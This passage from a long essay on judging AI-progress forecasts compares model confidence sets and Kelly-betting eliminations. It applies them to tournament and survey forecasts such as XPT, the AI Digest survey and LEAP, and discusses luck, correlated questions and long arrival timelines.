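Some methods don't need any entrant to be correct, because they look only for the best of the forecasts entered. The procedure in *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) keeps the forecasts that the data have not shown to be worse than the best one entered. The user chooses a measure of loss, such as squared error, and the procedure tests whether all the forecasts have the same expected loss. If the test finds a difference, the procedure removes a poor performer and tests the rest again, until it finds no difference. The remaining forecasts form the model confidence set, which contains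 the best forecast, or all the best forecasts if several tie, with a stated probability.

There is always a best entrant in this sense, even if all of them are bad. But the method assumes that the expected difference in loss between any two forecasts stays constant over time. Its guarantee is only approximate when data are limited, and it applies only to a single check at a fixed time. These limitations are awkward for AI timelines, where questions are few and forecasters change their methods.

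Hansen and colleagues tried the method on US inflation forecasts. Few forecasts remained in the set in a period of volatile inflation, but more remained in a calmer period, when the data were less informative. A "no change" rule based on the previous month's inflation was in the set for neither period, while one based on the past year's inflation had the smallest squared error in the calmer period. An organiser who enters a simple rule as a benchmark should therefore try more than one version of it.

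The model confidence set often keeps entrants that Kelly betting drops. In the example with 200 questions, 80 resolved "yes", and the 60% entrant finished with 111 times as much money as the 20% entrant. With 77 "yes" answers, the 20% entrant would have finished ahead by about two to one. That difference of three is well within chance, since the number of "yes" answers would typically vary by about seven between sets of 200. A test of average log loss would put the gap between the entrants at 0.4 standard errors and keep both. It would need more than 5,000 questions to separate them reliably. A test of squared error would never separate them, because the two forecasts are equally far from the true 40%.

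Kelly betting produces a clear winner much sooner than the model confidence set because it assumes that one of the forecasts is right. If the true chance had to be either 60% or 20%, then 80 "yes" answers out of 200 would favour 60% by 111 to 1. The model confidence set doesn't make this assumption, so it has to estimate from the data how much of the gap in their performance is due to luck.

The methods also treat a single terrible forecast differently. Suppose two entrants agree on 99 questions, but on the hundredth one gives 1% and the other 50%, and the event happens. The first entrant is left with 4% of its starting wealth and drops out under either rule at 1/20. Its average squared error is worse by only 0.007, and because the whole difference comes from one question, it would not be statistically significant. Dropping the entrant seems harsh if the event was a minor benchmark result,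 but if it was the early arrival of transformative AI, few people would want a summary that treated the two forecasts as equally good.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for constant differences between forecasters and a fixed stopping time. Its sets are valid at every moment and for any number of questions. The user must choose what "best" means: best on every question, best on average at every point so far, or best on average up to now. Under the last definition, a forecaster can drop out of the set and return. This happened with forecasts of wind gusts in Germany, where some methods became competitive again after the weather service updated its underlying model.

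The main versions of the method require a known limit on how much two entrants' losses can differ. The log score has no such limit in general, but with the 1% floor on probabilities, two entrants' scores on a yes-or-no question can differ by at most 4.6.

These weaker assumptions make the method slow. Arnold and colleagues simulated 49 forecasters with different biases and degrees of confidence, only one of which was ideal. After 1,000 rounds, about eight remained on average, and the ideal one had not dropped out in any of 1,000 runs. The older method, applied repeatedly to the same data, left fewer forecasters but kept the ideal one only about 80% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Arnold and colleagues also applied their method to six models that forecast weekly US deaths from Covid-19. The two that combined many teams' forecasts stayed in the set throughout. One epidemiological model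 dropped out before a naive baseline that predicted each week would resemble the last.

In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) track the average difference in score between two forecasters, with an interval that is valid at every moment. They assume almost nothing except that scores are bounded, and they allow outcomes to depend on the forecasts. They compared FiveThirtyEight's probabilities for 25,165 baseball games with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but the interval took about 10,000 games to show it.

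No AI competition will have 10,000 questions. With a few dozen, these methods would probably keep almost every entrant, so readers would learn little about which forecasts had done badly. Publishing a model confidence set beside the surviving set would still be useful. If an entrant is in the model confidence set but has dropped out of the betting, it may have been eliminated because of a handful of answers or one extreme forecast, and readers can look at those questions.

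## A worked competition with real AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives both groups' probabilities for four AI results, which is enough for a small competition.

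The two groups suit this competition because they kept disagreeing. They spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar) dates the last forecasts to 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

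### Four AI results

Both groups forecast AI scores on MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks from Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. AI did better than either group expected on all four.

The wealth figures in the next table are a new calculation from the Institute's published probabilities, since the Institute ran no betting. Each group starts with 50 units and bets the full Kelly stake. The calculation multiplies the four probabilities as if the results were independent, although all four depended on the same advances in AI.

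| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Market price | Superforecasters' wealth | Experts' wealth | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 30.3 | 69.7 | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 19.6% | 11.1 | 88.9 | 8 to 1 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 40.9% | 5.5 | 94.5 | 17 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 1.5 | 98.5 | 65 to 1 |

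On MATH, the market price of the actual result is the average of 9.3% and 21.4%, or 15.4%. The experts' probability is 1.39 times the price, so their 50 units become 69.7. They now have more money than the superforecasters, so the next price is closer to their forecast. By the Olympiad question, the price nearly equals the experts' forecast, so they gain little, but the superforecasters still lose nearly three quarters of what they have left.

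After three questions the superforecasters have 11% of their starting wealth and about 1/17 of the experts' wealth, so they survive a cut-off of 1/20 under both the starting-wealth rule and the leader rule. The Olympiad result reduces them to 3% of their starting wealth and 1/65 of the experts', which eliminates them under both rules. By the coverage bound for two equal entrants, a correct forecast would have at most a 2.6% chance of dropping below 1/20 of its starting wealth.

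The Institute also averages the four probabilities, which gives 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts, a lead of 2.5 to 1 for the experts. Betting with the same forecasts gives the experts a lead of 65 to 1 because the ratios between the individual probabilities multiply.

But the experts didn't forecast these results well either. Their four probabilities multiply to 0.2%. Someone who had given each result 50% would have finished with 31 times as much money as the experts. If that person had been a third entrant, the leader rule would have eliminated the experts too. The starting-wealth rule would have kept them, with 9% of their original stake.

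### How secure the elimination is

The superforecasters' elimination depends on a very small difference in one forecast. If they had given the Olympiad gold a 4% chance instead of 2.3%, they would have finished with 2.6 units and survived under the starting-wealth rule.

A difference that small could come from how the analysts fitted a curve to the forecasts. For another question in the tournament, about the date of advanced AI, Hadshar reports forecasters' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the Olympiad question used the same percentiles, a typical forecaster never stated the 2.3% chance for 2025. That year would fall before the forecaster's 5th percentile date, so the 2.3% would come from the curve the analysts drew through the three points.

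The boundaries of the outcomes matter even more. The Institute's summary gives probabilities of "the achieved outcomes" on the three benchmarks, but not the range of scores that each outcome covers. If the experts gave a 21.4% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, part of that 21.4% belongs to higher scores that AI didn't reach. An organiser who had divided the scores into narrow bins in advance would have paid out only on the bin containing the actual score.

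We assume that all four pairs of figures are chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred, and that both groups' forecasts are bell curves of the same width. We can then use the curves to calculate the probability each group gave to a narrow bin around each actual result.

| Result | Experts' lead if the published figures are the bets | Experts' lead with narrow bins |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 | 1.8 |
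| MMLU | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Olympiad gold | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| All four multiplied | 65 | 16 |

With narrow bins, the superforecasters keep 5.8 units and survive under both rules. The bell curves are an assumption, and the published figures may already refer to bins. The experts come out ahead on every question either way, so their lead is much more secure than the superforecasters' elimination.

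The forecasts are also less precise than their decimal places make them look. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median probability of 15% that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median for the same event by 2100 was 5%, although allowing 30 more years can't make it less likely. Hadshar points out the inconsistency, and notes that this survey, unlike the tournament, did not reward accuracy. The two medians differ by a factor of three, more than the gap between the two groups on MATH or QuALITY.

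### The tournament's other questions

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

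We can't calculate how much money would have changed hands, because a median doesn't show how much probability a group gave to the actual result. But it wouldn't have taken much to change who survived. If each of the two climate results had favoured the superforecasters by a factor of 1.8, they would have ended with just over 1/20 of the experts' wealth. If elimination is permanent, the superforecasters would also have needed the climate questions to settle before the Olympiad question.

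The Institute compared the superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, so the experts are different people on different questions. If the same bankrolls carried over from AI to climate, climate specialists would be betting with money that AI specialists had won. An organiser who wants to know whose AI forecasts did well should keep a separate account for AI questions.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is compatible with the experts' lead of 65 to 1 on four of the questions. If equal accuracy meant equal total log scores, the superforecasters would only have needed to gain 13% on each of the other 34 questions, on average, to cancel it.

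Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

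The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The AI questions were of neither kind, so the overall result doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the experts on MATH. But it suggests that an organiser who runs all 38 questions without a "trend continues" entrant may declare the wrong winner.

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In this tournament, short-run accuracy was therefore little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

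### What could still change by 2030

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The next table shows how this question would affect the two groups if they carried over their wealth from the four AI results.

| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Superforecasters' wealth | Experts' wealth | Experts' lead |
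|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1.5 | 98.5 | 65 to 1 |
| Yes | 0.2 | 99.8 | 582 to 1 |
| No | 1.7 | 98.3 | 59 to 1 |

A "no" would hardly help the superforecasters, because the experts also thought "no" was very likely. The superforecasters would need about 50 independent questions like this one, all resolving "no", to catch up. The 9% is the median forecast of only five AI experts, so a few different volunteers could have changed it a lot.

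It will take much longer to learn which group better forecast the arrival of advanced AI itself. The question described a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level coding problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046 and an interval from 2029 to 2100. A system arriving in 2033 would fall within only the experts' interval, while one arriving in 2050 would fall within both.

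### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Forecasters could also give an 80% credible interval, and each question received between 111 and 149 valid intervals.

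| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
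| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so that row's interval figure may use the older score.)

Forecasters who expected faster progress would have won money on Cybench and especially on revenue, while those who expected slower progress would have won on SWE-Bench and public concern. The medians don't show how much they would have won. Two people could both have given $16 billion as their median for revenue while one gave a 20% chance to anything above $30 billion and the other 1%. After the actual result of $30.4 billion, the first would have 20 times as much money as the second. The intervals help a little, because someone who left 10% on each side of an interval that ended below $30.4 billion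 gave the actual revenue at most a 10% chance.

The survey also asked forecasters directly for the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so the organiser of a competition would have had to cancel bets on it.

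The probabilities that the median forecaster gave to the three outcomes multiply to 11.7%, compared with 12.5% for an entrant that always said 50%. If each had started with 50 units of wealth, the median forecaster would have finished with 48 and the other entrant with 52. The median forecaster's gains from being right about cybersecurity and autonomy did not quite make up for its loss from giving the third outcome only 30%.

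People with short timelines were no better at forecasting AI benchmark scores than people with longer ones. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 had an average score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the rest, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch points out that people such as Lifland and Erdil can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about timelines, because they disagree about how much we can learn from benchmarks. Bets on benchmark scores would move little money between those two, however many questions the organiser asked.

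The survey also shows why everyone should submit forecasts on the same date. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the new score was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents overcorrected slightly. Bets between the two groups would mostly have rewarded people for answering late.

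### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel, LEAP, that regularly forecasts AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

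The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has since checked some of its forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The next table lists the questions that have enough detail to compare forecasts.

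| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%; most panellists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%; average well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours; Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
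| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd would have gained from the typical panellist on the first two questions, but we again can't calculate how much from the medians. The third question allows a rough calculation. A panellist with a median of three hours gave a 50% chance to anything longer. Todd's range was about five to nine hours, so Todd must have been nearly certain that the figure would pass three. On a simple bet about whether it would, Todd would have finished with almost twice as much money as the panellist. A median gives the probability for only this one bet, so the organiser may be unable to calculate final wealth even when a forecast misses by a lot.

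Some questions did not favour the faster forecasters. Most of these forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd also predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may prove too high, though the actual figure could still fall within Todd's interval.

The panel's data could support a better competition than the published medians do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in its eighth wave the panel revisited a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. An organiser with both sets of answers could run both the fixed and the revised accounts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with accuracy tracked for each type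 of forecaster. These tournaments would also have to publish whole probability distributions to be useful for betting.

AI systems could also enter the competition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on its benchmark. The LEAP panel's fifth wave had asked when AI would *beat* superforecasters there, not when it would match them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the Institute's summary of the panel's answer made superforecasters sound more bullish than its full report did.

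### The Millennium Prize surprise

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward, was about 2054. The median LEAP expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so an organiser would have to say in advance whether a published solution settles the question. The comparisons below assume that it does.

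Neither forecast specifies how much probability it assigned to 2026. A median of 2054 is compatible with either a 10% or a 0.1% chance by the end of 2026. If researchers with those two views started with equal money and bet against each other, the first would end up with 100 times as much as the second if the forecast event happened by then. Todd at least gave a probability for a short period, 7% by December 2027, but now calls it "woefully off".

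Someone who erred in the opposite direction might still have finished ahead of Todd. A list of predictions compiled by the LessWrong user jessicata includes one from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did. Suppose an entrant gave 60% to any AI doing so in 2025 and, after losing that bet, 60% again for 2026. The entrant would have given a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% to what actually happened, a miss in 2025 and a success in 2026. Todd gave it at most 7%, so the entrant would have finished with at least 3.4 times Todd's money.

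### AI 2027 and the company leaders

AI 2027 did well in Todd's comparison. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. The scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The AI 2027 scenario has to be turned into numerical forecasts before it can enter the betting, and it isn't obvious which numbers to use. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measured progress in the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central AI 2027-speed trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's original published curve, which contained an error. An entrant based on the corrected curve would therefore have been almost exactly right, while one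 based on the published curve would have been much too fast.

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate the pace of AI progress, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. But most of the notable predictions about 2025 in jessicata's list overestimated AI, though jessicata admits that people who make such predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. One was from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessicata judged this false in the relevant sense by September, and commenters disagreed about which code he had meant.

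Few of these predictions came with a probability, so the leaders' wealth depends on how the organiser interprets words like "likely". If "within six months" means an 80% chance, and a sceptic gives the same event 20%, each missed deadline divides the leader's wealth by four relative to the sceptic's. Three misses would put the leader 64 to 1 behind, almost exactly as far as the superforecasters fell on the four AI results. That would eliminate the leader even if all three events happened a few months later. With bins for later dates, the leader could win some of the money back, but only if they had said in advance how to spread the remaining 20% across those bins.

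## Whether survivors show skill or only fit the evidence so far

Four AI results were enough to eliminate the superforecasters, and three missed deadlines would have eliminated a company leader. With so few questions, an entrant can survive through luck, or through general optimism about AI that happened to be right for the period. Surviving a longer and more varied set of questions would be better evidence of skill, and economists have studied how good that evidence can get.

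### The case for skill

The market selection hypothesis holds that traders with accurate beliefs gradually take money from traders with inaccurate ones. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved a version of it for traders who are equally patient, meaning that they discount future spending at the same rate. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a wide class of complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome.

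Survival may not show forecasting skill if traders differ in patience or markets are incomplete. A patient trader with poor forecasts can outlast an impatient one with good forecasts by reinvesting more. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a similar problem in incomplete markets. If some traders are far too optimistic about an asset, its price may rise so high that well-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less, which then drives them out of the market.

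Neither problem arises with play money. Nobody can spend it, so every entrant reinvests everything. Every answer to every question also has its own contract. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) analyses a very similar market. If one trader's probabilities are correct, that trader's share of the money tends towards 100%.

However, the result is about the long run, which may be very long. Suppose events of some kind happen half the time. An entrant that forecasts 50% will typically need about 13 questions to have 20 times as much money as a rival that forecasts 20%, and nearly 150 to have the same lead over a rival that forecasts 60%. A few dozen questions can therefore identify bad forecasters but can't reliably rank good ones.

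### Luck among many entrants

Luck matters more as the number of entrants grows. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines a fair coin and a crowd of traders, each certain of a different sequence of tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, so 1,024 such entrants cover them all. One of them must be right, and it takes everyone else's money. If another entrant joins and forecasts 50% on every toss, it finishes with what it started with while the lucky one has 1,024 times as much, so the leader rule would eliminate the only entrant with the correct probability.

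Less extreme guessers can also do well. Suppose 20 entrants know nothing about ten even-chance questions, and each tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to say 70% or 30%. The chance that at least one of them leans the right way on eight or more questions is about two in three. That entrant will have at least five times as much money as one that correctly said 50% throughout.

Massari's main example is closer to forecasts about the pace of AI. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, so an early run of red makes later reds more likely. Insiders see the urn before every draw, so they always give the correct probability. Outsiders each pick one probability of red at the start and never change it. If 14 of the first 20 draws are red, an outsider who happened to pick 70% has four times as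 much money as an insider with the same starting wealth. After 70 reds in 100 draws, that outsider has nearly nine times as much. In Massari's market, where traders also choose how much to save and are less cautious than Kelly bettors, the insiders eventually lose everything.

Nobody could have known at the start that 70% would turn out best. In the same way, if a competition has entrants for every plausible pace of AI progress, one of them will match the actual pace, and the match alone doesn't show skill.

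### Questions that share a cause

Unlike the coin tosses, AI questions tend not to be separate tests, because a better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science at once.

Suppose a slow entrant gives each of four events a 10% chance, a fast entrant gives each 25%, and all four happen. The fast entrant gave each event 2.5 times the probability that the slow one did. If both thought the events were independent, the ratios multiply to about 39 to 1. If both thought that either all four events or none would happen, the slow entrant gave the whole set 10% and the fast one 25%, so the ratio stays at 2.5 to 1.

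| What the entrants think about the four events | Slow entrant's probability for all four | Fast entrant's probability for all four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think they are independent | 0.01% | 0.39% | Fast leads 39 to 1 |
| Both think they are partly linked | 1.7% | 6.1% | Fast leads 3.6 to 1 |
| Both think they stand or fall together | 10% | 25% | Fast leads 2.5 to 1 |
| Only the slow entrant thinks they stand or fall together | 10% | 0.39% | Slow leads 26 to 1 |

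In the second row, the slow entrant's probabilities rise from 10% to 40%, 60% and 70% as the events happen one by one, and the fast entrant's rise from 25% to 50%, 65% and 75%. In the last row, the links reverse the result, because the slow entrant thought four breakthroughs were unlikely but understood that one would probably bring the others. An organiser who collects only the separate probabilities can't tell these four cases apart, and will pay out as if the first were true.

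The experts' lead of 65 to 1 in the tournament has the same weakness. If both groups thought that AI would win an Olympiad gold only if it also achieved the other three results, the lead would be 3.7 to 1, the ratio on the Olympiad question alone.

According to Todd, many forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. This was unclear in early 2025, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Suppose a forecaster gives each trend a 50% chance, and each of six benchmark questions has an 80% chance of a high score on the fast trend and a 20% chance on the slow one. The forecaster's probability of a high score is then 50% for each question. Now suppose all six scores come out high.

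The forecaster gave this result a 13% chance, which is half of 0.8⁶ plus a negligible amount for the slow trend. An entrant who said 80% every time gave it 26%, and so leads by 2 to 1. That seems fair, since the forecaster gave the fast trend a 50% chance and the other entrant treated it as certain. Multiplying the forecaster's six forecasts of 50% would wrongly give 1.6% and a lead of 17 to 1.

When questions resolve one at a time, the organiser can ask for new forecasts after each one. This forecaster would say 50%, then 68%, then 76%, then 79%, because each high score makes the fast trend more likely. Multiplying these forecasts gives the correct joint probability without anyone having to think about correlations.

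That doesn't work if six benchmark questions all resolve on 31 December. The organiser then needs a probability for every combination of answers, and six yes-or-no questions have 64 combinations. Few people would fill in a form that long. The organiser can more easily ask for the probability of each of two or three scenarios, such as "the fast trend continues", and a forecast for each question within each scenario.

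AI forecasters could handle more combinations than people can. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says that asking people for 2¹⁰ branches of a forecast would be crazy, but asking an AI for them would only make the bill somewhat larger. However, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, will B?" than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AIs were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

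An organiser who has only separate probabilities for a family of linked questions can still avoid the worst exaggeration by averaging the log scores instead of adding them. The four questions in the table then count as one, and the fast entrant leads by 2.5 to 1. This undercounts the evidence if the questions are partly independent, but it is safer than counting one surprise four times.

### A constant lean towards fast progress

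Someone who always expects AI to advance quickly will win in any period when it does. The economist Armen Alchian made this point about business profits in 1950, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI over 18 months, so a forecaster could have beaten the others just by being more optimistic.

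Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent results in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". We can't tell from one correct forecast whether it came from understanding mathematics and AI or from expecting AI to succeed at everything.

A lean can be skill if there was a good reason for it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks the people with the best records on AI succeeded by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. This was an advantage because most people were unwilling to do it. But it is a single insight, which a forecaster can apply to fifty questions without learning anything new, and it works only as long as the lines stay straight.

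Forecasters disagree about how much to trust these trends. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that extending the trends in AI benchmarks and revenue is now the cautious position, and that anyone who expects revenue growth to slow dramatically has the burden of proof. In the comments, Yarrow Bouchard replied that extrapolating a trend without explaining what causes it is "mysticism". Bouchard points out that investors can't choose shares by extending last year's price chart, and that about half of them may still think AI is a bubble even though they know what AI companies have earned over the past three years.

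Another comment shows how much a forecast depends on which trend the forecaster extends. An analyst who projected OpenAI's revenue in late 2025 assumed that growth would slow as it usually does at young software companies, where each doubling of revenue cuts the growth rate by a third to a half. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Extending that tripling to the end of the year would have given a forecast of about $800 billion in annualised revenue, but by September the actual figure was around $65 billion. For Anthropic, the analyst's rule would have given too low a forecast and extending the tripling gave one far too high, though both are reasonable readings of "the trend continues".

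### Arrival dates teach slowly, then all at once

Most benchmark questions resolve within a year or two, but a question about when transformative AI will arrive may stay open for decades. Suppose one entrant gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, and another gives it 2%. A year without arrival has a probability of 80% under the first forecast and 98% under the second, so it favours the second by a factor of 0.98/0.8, or 1.225. The year in which it arrives favours the first by a factor of 20/2, or 10.

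Both entrants start with half the money in the next table. If the ratio of the 2% entrant's money to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.225 a year, the 2% entrant needs about 15 years to lead by 20 to 1.

| Years without arrival | 20% entrant's share of the money | Its share if arrival comes the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | 12% | 57% |
| 15 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 15% |

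After ten quiet years, the 20% entrant is behind its rival by 7.6 to 1 and looks discredited. If transformative AI arrives in the eleventh year, the entrant leads by 1.3 to 1. Bayes' rule correctly lets one event outweigh a decade of evidence, but this makes the set of survivors in any given year depend heavily on whether AI has arrived yet. If entrants are permanently eliminated when they fall below 1/20 of the leader's wealth, the 20% entrant drops out after 15 years. Had it stayed in and AI arrived the following year, it would have finished with half its rival's wealth, which is too small a gap to justify excluding it.

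Even the final result is weak evidence of skill, because AI arrives only once and luck can't even out over repeated trials. If the true chance of arrival is 2% a year, the 20% entrant still has a 22% chance of finishing ahead, because it wins if arrival comes within the first 12 years. If the true chance is 20% a year, the 2% entrant has a 7% chance of finishing ahead.

Forecasts that concentrate their probability on the next few years are easier to test. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, an entrant who gave that date an 85% chance would fall behind, by a factor of 5.3, one who gave it 20%. Very long timelines are the hardest to test. The wealth of an entrant who says 2% a year and one who says "never" would differ by a factor of two only after 34 years without arrival. Until AI arrives, an entrant's wealth can't show whether a long timeline came from a careful forecast of slow progress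 or from a refusal to consider the question.

### When every entrant is wrong

All these examples are harder to interpret if no entrant is right. Blume and Easley show that in such a market the money still ends up with the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth. A 1966 paper by Robert Berk showed more generally that Bayesian updating concentrates on the least wrong models when the true one is missing.

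The "closest" entrant is the one that loses the least log score per question, on average, compared with someone who knows each event's true probability. This loss is the quantity D from the *Conditional Trees* study, where *p′* is the event's true probability and *p* is the entrant's. The entrant with the smallest D wins in the long run, even if its D is large.

Suppose four entrants start with equal money and give every question 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% respectively, and 21 of 30 events happen. The 40% entrant ends up with 105 times as much money as the 30% entrant and 99% of the total. The winning forecast was still 30 points below the actual rate of 70%, even though its share of the money looks like near-certainty. An entrant who said 50% every time would have had 21 times as much money as the winner, and one who said 70% about 250 times as much, but nobody entered those forecasts, so they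 weren't in the comparison.

In this example, the market price improves from 25% to about 40% because all the errors are in the same direction and selection removes the worst. When errors are in opposite directions, selection can make the price worse, as it did for the 60% and 20% entrants when the truth was 40%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market destroys the gains from balancing opposite biases when it selects the most accurate agent. Fractional Kelly betting can preserve some of that balance, but it also makes it harder to tell who did well.

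### Why good forecasters underestimate AI

Forecasts of AI look more like the first of those examples, because many strong forecasters have erred in the same direction. Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander, who calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", says top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

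One explanation is that forecasting habits that work elsewhere fail for AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that people who practise on short-range questions may learn that "things will change more slowly than you think". This is a good rule for predicting whether a government will fall by March, but it may be a bad one for predicting where a technology will be in ten years. Forecasters can't easily correct the habit, because long-range questions resolve too slowly to give anyone many chances to learn from them.

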